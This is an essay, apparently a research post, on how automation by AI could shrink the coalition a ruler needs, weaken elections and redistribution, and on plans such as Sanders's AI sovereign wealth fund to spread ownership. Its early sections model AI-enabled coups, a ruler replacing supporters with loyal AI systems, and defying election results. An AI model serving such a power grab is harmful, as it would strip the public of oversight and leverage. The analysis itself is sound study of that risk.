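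A ruler might need only 6,000 supporters, made up of the 4,000 robot operators who could replace America's soldiers and police and up to 2,000 essential AI researchers. If he had $5 trillion a year and could choose their replacements from a million other people, each supporter would receive about $84 million a year under the loyalty formula. The total would be about a tenth of his budget. Dividing the entire budget among 340 million Americans would give each person about $15,000.

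Those sums are not forecasts, because the model lets a challenger hand out the whole budget in his first year, which no real one could do, and treats the 6,000 as equally important. But it helps explain why such a small coalition would have little reason to admit anyone else. It also shows that a ruler would have to pay supporters more if their skills were rare. If only 12,000 people could do the work, a defector would have an even chance of a place under the next ruler, and each supporter would cost about $150 million. A ruler would therefore want AI that could quickly train or replace specialists, even before AI made them unnecessary.

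Supporters who expect machines to replace them have less reason to be loyal. In the earlier example with ten supporters, suppose each expects a 50 per cent chance every year that a machine will take his place, whoever is in charge. Future rewards then count for half as much, so δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the leader must pay out 552 a year instead of 101. The years just before full automation might be the most dangerous for a ruler, because his insiders would have the most to gain from a quick change of leader.

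### Old supporters, new supporters and machines

A ruler can also use a new industry to free himself from his present supporters. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist Kaire (2026) sees signs of this in China. One of President Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI firms that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If this new elite owes its success to Xi, he can rely on it when he bargains with established party and military figures. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

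His research also suggests that people outside the coalition could suffer while the old elite is still strong. He found that about half of autocracies committed more human rights abuses after opening up their economies. In Mexico, presidents repressed an opposition they had long tolerated, to reassure party insiders who feared the reforms would reduce their influence. Generals and officials who felt threatened by AI might demand similar reassurance.

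In the extreme case, a leader would replace all his staff with the loyal AI systems described in *AI-enabled coups* and have a coalition of one. But selectorate theory explains loyalty by supporters' fear of losing their privileged position, and a machine has no such position to lose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states also cannot count on devotion to the nation or the party to motivate machines, which can at best simulate it.

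A ruler who replaced his supporters with machines would no longer need to pay those supporters, but he would need to be sure that the machines obeyed him, which he probably could not check alone. Anyone who trained, inspected or could secretly alter the machines would belong to his coalition, whatever their official rank. He might use a second AI system to inspect the first, but someone would have to check that one too. Until he could verify for himself that the machines obeyed him, his coalition would probably include at least one other person, though it could be very small.

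### Whether elections would keep the coalition large

Elections can give power to people whose work nobody needs. Since 2011 British governments have raised the state pension nearly every year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent. Most pensioners do no paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and no major party has wanted to offend them. Their votes protect them only while governments that lose elections leave office.

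Suppose a president who has lost an election values staying in office at 100 and leaving peacefully, with a chance to run again, at 40. If he tries to stay and fails, he goes to prison, which he values at −100. If p is his chance of success, he will defy the result only if:

100p − 100(1 − p) > 40

He therefore defies the result only if his chance of success is more than 70 per cent. If he needs ten officials and commanders to cooperate, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, his chance of success is 35 per cent, so he leaves. If machines reduce the number he needs to three, his chance rises to 73 per cent, so he stays. Control of automated industry could also make office more valuable. If it made office worth 400 to him, he would need only a 28 per cent chance and would defy the result even if he needed all ten people.

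A ruler might not have to defy anything openly. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Rose Hadshar of the think tank Forethought thinks elections could continue on paper after losing their effect, according to an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi. This is close to the arrangement that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say leaders like best, because everyone could still vote while the group of supporters a ruler needs shrank. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, and concluded that automating work and armies would weaken several of the causes.

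These arguments show that a ruler could ignore voters more easily, but not that he would. Botswana's governing party had a lot to lose and still left office. A president also has to believe that he will get away with it, and independent courts, a divided command and election officials in thousands of districts all lower his chances. Automation would weaken these safeguards only if a government handed their work to systems it controlled from one place. If each state or county ran its own elections with its own staff, a president would still have to win over many people.

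A leader's own voters would also have reason to stop the leader from relying on fewer supporters. In the example with 1,000 citizens, a leader who no longer needed 500 supporters and kept only ten would give those ten more than before, but the other 490 would be left with nothing, like the people who had voted against the leader. The 490 may not see the danger in time, since each could hope to be among the ten. *On Selectorate Theory and the Narrowing Window*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that groups close to power would race to secure their places as the number needed fell. It offers no evidence for this, but those groups would have an incentive to do so. Voters would have to refuse to join that race while their refusal could still remove the leader from office.

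## Whether the remaining groups would side with everyone else

A ruler who needed only a few thousand supporters could ignore everybody else unless some group with leverage objected on their behalf. That group would lose money or safety by objecting, and the displaced majority would have little to offer in return. Economists and political scientists have studied a similar case, asking why the rich men who controlled European parliaments in the nineteenth century gave the vote to people who then taxed them.

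### Fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave way to avoid revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolt only in some years. The elite could pay them off in those years, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the unrest dies down. The vote solves this problem because a poor majority then sets the taxes every year. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later circulated a correction to the paper, but simple arithmetic is enough to illustrate the reasoning. If the elite pays T in each year of unrest, the payments are worth:

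T + T × δq / (1 − δ)

Here q is the chance of unrest in any later year, and δ is again the value of next year's money relative to this year's. Suppose δ is 0.9, the elite can pay at most 20 a year, and a revolt would bring the poor 10 a year for good, which is worth 100 to them now. If unrest comes in one year in ten, the payments are worth 38, which is too little to prevent a revolt. Giving the poor the vote would bring them 20 every year, which is worth 200, so it would prevent the revolt. If unrest comes in six years out of ten, the payments are worth 128, so the elite can keep the vote to itself.

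A well-organized working class may therefore win payments instead of power. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, and Chancellor Otto von Bismarck gave workers social insurance without letting their party govern. In Britain, where workers were less organized, Parliament widened the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park. Prime Minister Earl Grey had told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany. The timing suggests that their rulers feared revolution at home, although revolutions abroad also spread democratic ideas.

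Suppose machines put down revolts so reliably that only one in ten succeeds. Even if the rebels lose nothing by failing, a revolt is worth only 10 to them. If unrest occurs in one year in ten, the elite can prevent a revolt by paying about 5 in each year of unrest. It has to grant the vote only if a revolt has more than a 38 per cent chance of success. As revolts became easier to suppress, the elite would first lose its reason to extend rights and then its reason to pay much.

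The model also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 removed 2.8 million of them from the electorate. After automation, fear of revolt would protect people only while they could still threaten the elite, and soldiers could do the most to preserve that threat. If enough soldiers stood aside, a revolt's chance of success might rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

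### Rivalry among the powerful

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, think that the main pressure for democracy came from newly rich people who wanted protection from the state. Their model has a landed elite, a bourgeoisie of merchants and industrialists, and the masses. The landed elite rules and takes part of the others' income without providing any public services. The bourgeoisie can rebel to win a share of power, and will do so if:

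p × (income with a share of power − income without it) > cost of rebelling

The bourgeoisie's chance of winning a rebellion, p, rises as it grows richer relative to the landowners. Suppose the bourgeoisie keeps 70 under the landowners, would have the equivalent of 95 with a parliament of its own, and would lose 10 by rebelling. It rebels if p is above 40 per cent. The masses do nothing in this basic version, and their losses don't affect its decision.

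If Ansell and Samuels are right, industrial growth that makes incomes less equal should make democracy more likely, while unequal landholding should make it less likely. They report that two inequality datasets support both predictions. To illustrate, they compare Britain in 1867, which had an income Gini of 0.51 and was extending the vote, with China in 1880, which had a Gini of 0.24 and remained an empire.

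People who win rights in this way may not extend them to anyone else. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class, but Acemoglu and Robinson found little evidence that the middle class then wanted workers to vote. Lord Elcho, a Liberal opponent of wider voting, warned that it would enable "the poor to tax the rich". Most urban workers could not vote until 1867.

Owners of AI firms have a similar reason to want protection from the state. Anthropic relied on a federal court when the Trump administration punished it for limiting military use of Claude. Jack Ma had no independent court to turn to when Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing. Courts that protected such owners could also protect small savers, tenants and protesters.

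Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, found no evidence that inequality lowers the quality of democracy, and argue that democratic institutions can serve rich people's interests. This is some reason to think a very unequal society could keep real elections. But owners who supported elections to protect their property would have no reason to support high taxes. They would also need the public less if they had machines to defend them.

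### The need for customers

Another hope is that owners would share income because their firms need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, tests this with a model in which people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities. Each good has an owner who can mass-produce it more cheaply by employing skilled staff. AI replaces those staff, so the middle class disappears and all workers earn an unskilled wage. Makers of necessities save money and keep all their customers, while makers of luxuries lose theirs.

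Suppose the unskilled wage is 100 and each good sells for 10 and costs 5 to mass-produce. A tax on profits pays for a basic income.

| Tax on profits | Basic income per person | Goods each person buys | Owners' total profit after tax, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 33% | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| 50% | 33 | 13.3 | 33 |

The maker of the twelfth good wants a tax of 33 per cent, because without it nobody can afford the product. The makers of the first ten goods want no tax. At that rate they lose about 17 in total, while the makers of the eleventh and twelfth goods gain about 7. The outcome depends on how owners influence the government. If each owner counts equally and the government can collect enough tax, AI comes with a basic income. If influence goes to whoever pays most, the makers of necessities outbid the others and there is no basic income.

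Some owners might prefer to restrict AI. If the government cannot collect enough tax, the makers of luxuries would gain from a ban that kept skilled staff employed. Saint-Paul argues that a ban might also be more reliable than a tax, because firms can dodge a tax but cannot produce without paying their staff. If public pressure made high taxes unavoidable, the makers of necessities would want the ban instead.

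The model assumes that owners are too few to matter as buyers, so it leaves out most of the reply to the argument that firms need households as customers. Leicht points out that a shrinking group of owners could buy what firms sell. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to command a growing share of resources, and a firm that sells chips to data centres does not need to sell to millions of households.

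The model also includes an unskilled wage, which near-universal automation would remove. The makers of necessities would then lose customers too, but they couldn't recover the loss by paying people to buy from them. Suppose a firm pays 100 in tax, its customers receive the 100 and spend it all on the firm's goods, and the goods cost 60 to make. The firm is 60 worse off than if it had paid no tax and made nothing. It gains only if other firms pay most of the tax, and those firms would also want others to pay. The need for customers is therefore a weak reason for owners as a class to share their income, though it could divide them over who should pay.

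### Norms and family ties

People also help others because they think they should. Leicht describes three views of how far this would go. One, the "thin veneer" view, is that welfare and democracy exist only because ordinary people could strike or revolt, so neither would last long without that threat. Another, the "deep utopia" view, which he associates with Mechanize, is that people want to help one another and will do so once there is plenty for everyone. Spending on welfare and charity has grown for centuries, and AI could make a decent life cheap to provide.

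Leicht accepts that the growth in welfare is hard to dismiss. It continued even as smaller, high-technology armies replaced mass armies, a change that should have weakened ordinary people's leverage. He is less sure that a decent life would be cheap. The life of a coal miner in 1900 would cost little today, but nobody can buy it, because the goods and services on sale have changed.

He favours a third view, the "thick veneer". People support redistribution partly because most of them work, face similar risks and can imagine being in one another's place. He expects benefits to continue for some time after automation out of habit, then to shrink as the few who still have leverage come to see everyone else as freeloaders. His example is the Trump administration's dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, in 2025. Foreign aid's low cost, about 1 per cent of federal spending, did not protect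 the agency. But it had lasted more than 60 years even though the people it helped could not vote in the United States. Cold War strategy partly explains why it lasted, but the example fits slow decay better than sudden collapse.

Decay is much more dangerous when people cannot reverse it. Suppose a benefit has a 3 per cent chance of abolition each year. If voters have a 25 per cent chance each year of restoring it once it is gone, the benefit will exist about 89 per cent of the time in the long run. If nobody can restore it, it has a 47 per cent chance of surviving 25 years and a 22 per cent chance of surviving 50.

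Norms have worked best when the powerful had little to lose by following them. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for British women mostly to changing attitudes, since the suffragettes never seriously threatened a revolution. They add that women's votes had no major effect on redistribution from rich to poor, so the rich had less reason to resist. A basic income for most of the population would be much harder to secure through norms, because the rich would have more to lose.

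Family ties could at first lead people with leverage to side with everyone else, because nearly all of them would have relatives without it. But if each of the roughly 20,000 people working on AI at the leading companies had 20 close relatives and friends, that would be at most 400,000 people, about one American in 850. A rich engineer could also support her own relatives privately, which would remove a personal reason to campaign for everyone else.

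### What would stop them acting together

A group may want to help and still fail because each member leaves the sacrifice to others. Suppose an AI researcher would lose $1 million by joining a strike for a basic income, and her joining would raise its chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. She should join only if success is worth at least $2 billion to her, so self-interest alone wouldn't justify it. But if success would give 340 million people $10,000 each, the total gain is $3.4 trillion. If she cares about a stranger's dollar a thousandth as much as her own, success is worth $3.4 billion to her and she should join. Free-riding is therefore a smaller obstacle among people who care even slightly about strangers, provided they believe one more striker makes a difference.

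Separate deals may be a greater obstacle. Suppose a ruler would lose 30 if soldiers, power workers and AI staff all refused to work, 10 if any two of these groups refused, and 3 if only one did. Together they demand 20 for the public. The ruler can offer the soldiers 4 to keep working and then concede no more than 10 to the others. The soldiers would divide the 4 among themselves instead of getting a tiny share of 20. Earl Grey's reform had a similar effect, since it satisfied middle-class reformers and left out the workers who had also protested.

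Alliances are also harder when one group profits from replacing another. Companies that invested in driverless lorries opposed the drivers' union in California, and employees of AI companies own shares that should gain value as machines take over other people's jobs. Even workers at the same firm can fall out, as Samsung's did over bonuses.

### Which alliances are likely

Two groups could also form an alliance that harms everyone else, so the table shows the chance of an alliance separately from its likely effect on the displaced majority.

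| Groups | What they have in common | Chance of an alliance | Effect on the displaced majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers and licensed professionals | public money for care and schools | high | helpful |
| Large owners and police | protection of property | high | harmful if it defends the owners' rule |
| Large owners and small savers | fear of seizure | high, but narrow | helps only people with savings |
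| AI staff and the owners of their companies | the share price | high until staff sell | little |
| AI staff and judges | courts that can restrain a government | moderate | helpful while officials obey rulings |
| AI staff and soldiers | human control of weapons | uncertain | very helpful |
| Licensed workers and owners of AI firms | little | low | little |

Carers and teachers have a financial reason to support public payments. In the earlier example, carers' total wages fell to 10 when owners, who receive 80 a year, spent a tenth of their income on human services and everyone else spent a fifth of theirs. If the government moves 40 from the owners to displaced people, those wages rise to 15. Many carers and teachers also hold licences, and unions in California have already campaigned for laws that protect workers outside their own membership. But these groups could do little harm to a government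 that ran on machines, so their support would matter most while elections still counted.

Owners and police have more power together than apart, but their alliance may not last. Armed allies may take power for themselves, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of military dictatorship, and owners have a reason to replace them with robots.

AI staff took some risk with their own wealth when they signed the July 2026 letter asking for a slower pace. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than striking, and people whose shares have made them rich would find it harder to support a large wealth tax.

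Acemoglu and Robinson discuss a theory that helps explain why soldiers might be better allies on redistribution. A middle group with less than average wealth gains from a tax whose revenue is shared equally. If the group expects to lose power, it can give the poor the vote so that the tax continues afterwards. Average household wealth in the United States is more than $1 million because the richest hold so much, and most soldiers have far less. Soldiers who expected robots to replace them would have a reason to secure rights for everyone while they could still insist on them.

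Acemoglu and Robinson don't think this theory explains what happened in Britain, and their account of Sweden suggests that such an alliance needs help to succeed. The Swedish Liberals, who partly represented the middle class, joined the Social Democrats in government in 1917 and proposed votes for all men. Conservatives blocked the proposal, then gave way in late 1918, when an economic crisis, mass protests and the German revolution made them fear a revolution at home.

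Soldiers and AI staff could make a more specific demand: that a person approve each use of force. Soldiers would keep their jobs, and the staff who opposed autonomous weapons would get a limit that no single company could drop. The two groups would not need to agree about taxes. But they would have to agree on this demand before the weapons worked well enough to replace the soldiers, and the staff would be asking their own employers to give up military sales.

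## Spreading ownership of AI more widely

An alliance requires people with leverage to give something up for people without it. Another approach is to make everyone an owner of AI while ordinary voters still have the power to insist on it. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and President Trump both said that the public should own part of the AI industry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wanted the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026).

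Any plan to spread ownership of AI more widely has to specify who pays in, who legally owns the shares, who votes them, who gets the money and who can undo the plan.

### How Sanders's bill would work

Sanders wants to create a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a government owns. The largest AI companies would finance it through a one-time 50 per cent tax on their equity, paid in shares. He estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

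According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would fall on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Smaller companies would owe it once they reached that size. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

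Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each company would double its number of shares, halving the value of each. Most of the loss would fall on the richest tenth of households, but index funds and pension schemes would lose too. The seven largest US technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026). If those companies did nothing but AI, someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $17,000, though their share of the public fund would be worth more than that on paper.

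The Treasury would hold the shares in a trust fund, however, so no citizen would own any of them. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list from Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's solvency.

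Exactly half the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. If a company then sold new shares to other investors, increasing its share count by 10 per cent, the fund's stake would fall from 50 to about 45 per cent.

Each year 5 per cent of the fund's value would go to the Treasury for direct payments and for services such as health care, education and housing. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders accepts that many AI companies do not yet make a profit (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). Because a company must pay its other shareholders the same dividend as the fund, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to give the public $350 billion. Large American companies typically pay out a little over 1 per cent of their value a year. At 1 per cent,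 the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

A later Congress could change or abolish all of this with an ordinary law.

### What others proposed

Governor Newsom wants a "national public equity fund" that would take a major stake in the new economy. *Newsom calls for a national billionaires' tax* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Newsom also proposed a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million and higher corporate taxes, whose revenue could pay for retraining, child care, free college and health care. Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026) describes a fund that would support displaced workers. Newsom has not said how the fund would get its stake or who would vote the shares.

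Trump has talked about giving the public pieces of AI companies so that it "essentially becomes a partner". In a TIME interview, he answered "I might" when asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a stake of 5 per cent. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, that stake would be worth about $206 per American. If the government paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each person would get about $8 a year.

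The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chip maker Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for almost 10 per cent of the company and got no board seat. These stakes belong to the government, and no law entitles citizens to income from them. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but an executive order cannot create one, as the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

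OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together who would pay into it. In November its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also suggested new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*), though these would help only people who still had an employer.

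Dario Amodei thinks public income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces demand for labour. In the June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, and mentions "universal capital accounts" as an alternative. Sanders says Anthropic, too, has proposed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic listed them among ideas for responding to severe job losses, but said the list did not necessarily represent its own position.

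In Britain, Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of a company's gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped create them. The state could, for example, offer a faster connection to the electricity grid, which some developers would otherwise wait years to get. DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders answers that companies trained AI on humanity's collective knowledge. Byrne's plan is less open to DeHaven's objection, because the government would be charging for something it controls.

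If so, it is odd that only Americans would benefit. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, $7 trillion comes to about $850 each, and a 4 per cent annual payout would give each person about $34 a year.

### Accounts and computing power in individual hands

A government could also give each person an asset. Under a tax law that Trump signed in July 2025, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and employers can pay part of that. The accounts hold low-cost funds of US shares, and the child cannot normally take money out before the year she turns 18. If the $1,000 grew by 7 per cent a year, it would be worth about $3,400 by then, which is too little to live on. The scheme also gives adults nothing except a way to save for their children.

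Britain's Labour government gave children born from September 2002 at least £250 each through the Child Trust Fund. The coalition government that took office in 2010 ended the payments for children born after 2 January 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them.

Individual ownership has a different weakness, which is that people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state firms. Many people were short of cash and sold theirs for the equivalent of $10 or $20. Managers and investors collected the vouchers, and within a few years a small group controlled much of Russian industry. A government that wanted ownership to stay widespread would probably have to forbid sales, as Sanders's bill does for the public fund.

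Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that citizens could hold cryptographic keys to shares of a country's computing power. A cryptographic key is a secret number that proves who is giving a command. If chipmakers designed AI chips to run only with a valid key, each citizen's key could unlock an equal share of computing time. Citizens could use that time themselves or rent it to companies. They could also withhold it, which they could not do with a dividend.

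### What $7 trillion would pay

Dividing $7 trillion among 340 million people gives about $20,600 each. A payout of 4 per cent would be about $820 a year, and the 5 per cent in Sanders's bill would be about $1,030. The fund's value would determine how that changed:

payout per person after n years = 0.04 × $20,600 × (1 + g)^n

Here g is the fund's yearly growth after it has made its payments. The table assumes that the population stays the same.

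| Growth a year (g) | Payout now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $820 | $820 | $820 |
| 5% | $820 | $1,340 | $2,190 |
| 10% | $820 | $2,140 | $5,540 |
| 20% | $820 | $5,100 | $31,600 |

The fund would need about $127 trillion to pay everyone $15,000 a year, nearly twice the value of all the shares American households owned at the end of 2025. At 10 per cent growth, the fund would take 30 years to reach that size, and many people might lose their wages long before then.

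The value of such stakes can also fall. The government's Intel stake rose to $61 billion in 2026 and then dropped to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A proportional fall would cut the $820 payout to about $550.

A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value a year would, like a small saver, fall behind billionaires who spent almost nothing. If both earned 14 per cent a year, the fund's size relative to their fortunes would halve in 20 years.

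### Public support and prospects in late 2026

For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. It asked 849 of them about a senator's proposal to require AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69 per cent supported it, though only 21 per cent strongly. When the question named Senator Bernie Sanders, 64 per cent of the other 841 people supported the proposal. The margin of error for each half is about 4 points, so the gap may be due to chance.

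Financial Express reported that 69 per cent supported "forcing" companies to hand over shares, a stronger word than the poll used. The poll offered no neutral answer and did not mention who would vote the shares, how much people might receive or what shareholders would lose. In a separate poll earlier that month, the same firm let 1,000 adults pick any of seven policies. A dividend funded by taxing AI companies and data centres came top with 39.9 per cent, just ahead of free retraining with 37.3 per cent (Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026)). The public seems to like the idea of a share in AI's profits, but these polls don't measure how well that support would hold up against an opposing campaign.

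No national fund existed by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sanders would have to reintroduce his bill in January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Trump could veto it, and even if every House Democrat voted to override him, they would be about 30 votes short. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*).

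The courts could be another obstacle. A reader commenting on *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) pointed out that the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". The bill calls the levy a tax, which needs no compensation. If judges ruled that it was a taking, the government would owe shareholders about $7 trillion, more than it collects in a year.

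### How Alaska's and Norway's funds have fared

Alaskans created the Alaska Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, after oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties goes into the fund. Legislators may spend its earnings but not its principal. Since 1982, nearly every resident has received an equal yearly dividend.

Residents successfully defended the dividend for a long time. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83 per cent said no. Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. A state senator and two former colleagues sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the dividend depends on a yearly budget decision like any other spending.

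The fund now holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. A 2018 law lets legislators draw roughly 5 per cent of its average value each year and decide how to divide the money between dividends and government spending. In 2025 most of the draw went to government, and the dividend was $1,000, the lowest ever after inflation. The alternative was to tax residents' income, which Alaska doesn't do. An income tax would have cost the rich more, whereas a smaller dividend costs a poor family as much as a rich one.

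Norwegians benefit from their country's petroleum fund through public services and pensions, not a dividend. The state set up the fund in 1990 and puts all its petroleum revenue into it. By Zuckerman's account, the fund has grown to well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per person. Governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, which would be nearly $12,000 per person. The fund has had bad years, including a loss of 14 per cent in 2022, but politicians have mostly kept to the spending rule.

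| Scheme | Who pays in | Who holds title | Who votes or decides | Who gets the money | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | owners of large AI companies | US Treasury | seven commissioners | Americans, in cash and services | Congress and the president |
| US stake in Intel | taxpayers | US government | government officials | US Treasury | the president |
| US children's accounts | taxpayers, families, employers | the child | fund managers | the child, as an adult | Congress |
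| Computing keys | whoever buys the chips | each citizen | each citizen | each citizen | whoever controls the chips |
| Alaska's fund | the state, from royalties | the state | appointed trustees | residents and the state budget | legislators (dividend), voters (principal) |
| Norway's fund | the state, from petroleum | the state | the central bank | the state budget | parliament |

### Income or leverage

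An American with a stake in Sanders's fund could not sell it or vote it, so she would have nothing to withhold. If she disliked how a company behaved, she could only vote for a different senator or president at the next election.

The commissioners would have limited control rights, since shareholders usually vote on directors and mergers, not on which contracts to sign or whom to dismiss. Sanders wants the commission to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, but it would probably need people on company boards to do that. He wrote that the government would have equal representation on each board, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*, but the bill's summary mentions only voting shares. At OpenAI, a foundation appoints every director, so owning half the shares might not give the public any board seats unless the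 law overrode that arrangement.

Norway's fund shows how little a small stake can do. In November 2025 it voted its holding of just over 1 per cent of Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75 per cent of the votes were in favour.

A large public stake could also help a ruler. He would need only four loyal commissioners to control half the votes at every large AI company, instead of having to win over or remove the heads of several companies separately. The bill's limit of four commissioners from one party might not stop him. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for misconduct or neglect.

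The government could spread this power by letting each adult vote an equal part of the fund's shares. Most people would not study the questions, but they could choose among published voting policies, as some BlackRock clients do. A ruler who wanted to control the companies would then have to persuade or coerce tens of millions of people. The votes would give people leverage only as long as courts made companies obey their shareholders.

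Keys to computing power would work differently, because machines would stop if people refused to unlock them. If 30 per cent of citizens withheld their keys, the country would lose 30 per cent of its locked computing power. But the government or the chip makers could release software that removed the lock. Chips also lose value quickly. At a loss of 30 per cent a year, the chips that citizens controlled at the start would keep only 17 per cent of their value after five years. Citizens would keep their leverage only if every new generation of chips came with locks too.

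Owning AI shares could also weaken the public's willingness to regulate AI. If a safety rule reduced the fund's value by 10 per cent, each person's stake would fall by about $2,060 and her yearly payout by $82. Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect that AI companies offer shares because they expect to get back more in favourable policy. Schneier and Sanders would prefer to tax the companies' energy use and have governments build public AI. DeHaven argues that the government, which buys from these companies and investigates them, could not be a neutral referee if it owned part of them.

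### Whether the state could cancel it

The main objection to all these plans is that a state can cancel ownership stakes that people cannot defend. Argentina's government took over private pension accounts within weeks, even though the savers still had jobs and votes. If a government tried to take the fund's money after near-universal automation, people would be unable to strike and might struggle to revolt.

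One reply is that when many owners vote, they can protect a payment that everyone receives. Alaska partly supports this. Its dividend survived intact for 17 years after the 1999 vote, and legislators have never dared to abolish it. But they have cut it to less than a fifth of what the yearly draw could pay each resident, even though the state's elections work.

Constitutional protection has helped preserve public funds. Texas has had a constitutionally protected school fund since the nineteenth century. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its Permanent Fund, which legislators have not spent, but does not guarantee the dividend, which they have cut. Protection therefore has to cover the payments to people as well as the money in the fund. US courts would not protect such payments on their own. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that workers who had paid into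 Social Security, the federal pension system, had no property right to their benefits, so Congress could change them. An account in a person's own name would be easier to defend in court than a claim on a government fund.

A third reply is to hold assets abroad, where the home government cannot seize the factories or change the company law. Kuwait's foreign investments supported its government in exile after Iraq invaded in 1990. But foreign assets would not protect citizens from their own government, which could bring the money home or stop paying it out. Foreign governments can also cut owners off from their assets. Norway's fund held about $3 billion in Russian shares before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and could not sell them after the Moscow stock exchange closed and Russia restricted sales by foreigners.

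Votes inside companies are the weakest of these defences against a government, because a ruler who ignores elections would have no reason to respect a shareholders' meeting. They could be useful earlier, when directors elected by millions of citizens might refuse to build systems loyal only to the president, making it harder for him to become able to ignore everyone.

### Ownership and basic income

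For a government, taking half of a company's shares is much like imposing a permanent 50 per cent tax on everything the company pays to shareholders. The government could therefore raise the same money by tax, without having to own shares, and send it out as a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

A tax can also draw on the whole economy. Most of the gains from railways went to their users. If most of the gains from AI likewise went to the firms that used it, a tax on all profits would reach those gains, but a fund that owned only AI companies would miss them. OpenAI's proposal to invest in firms that use AI would reduce this problem.

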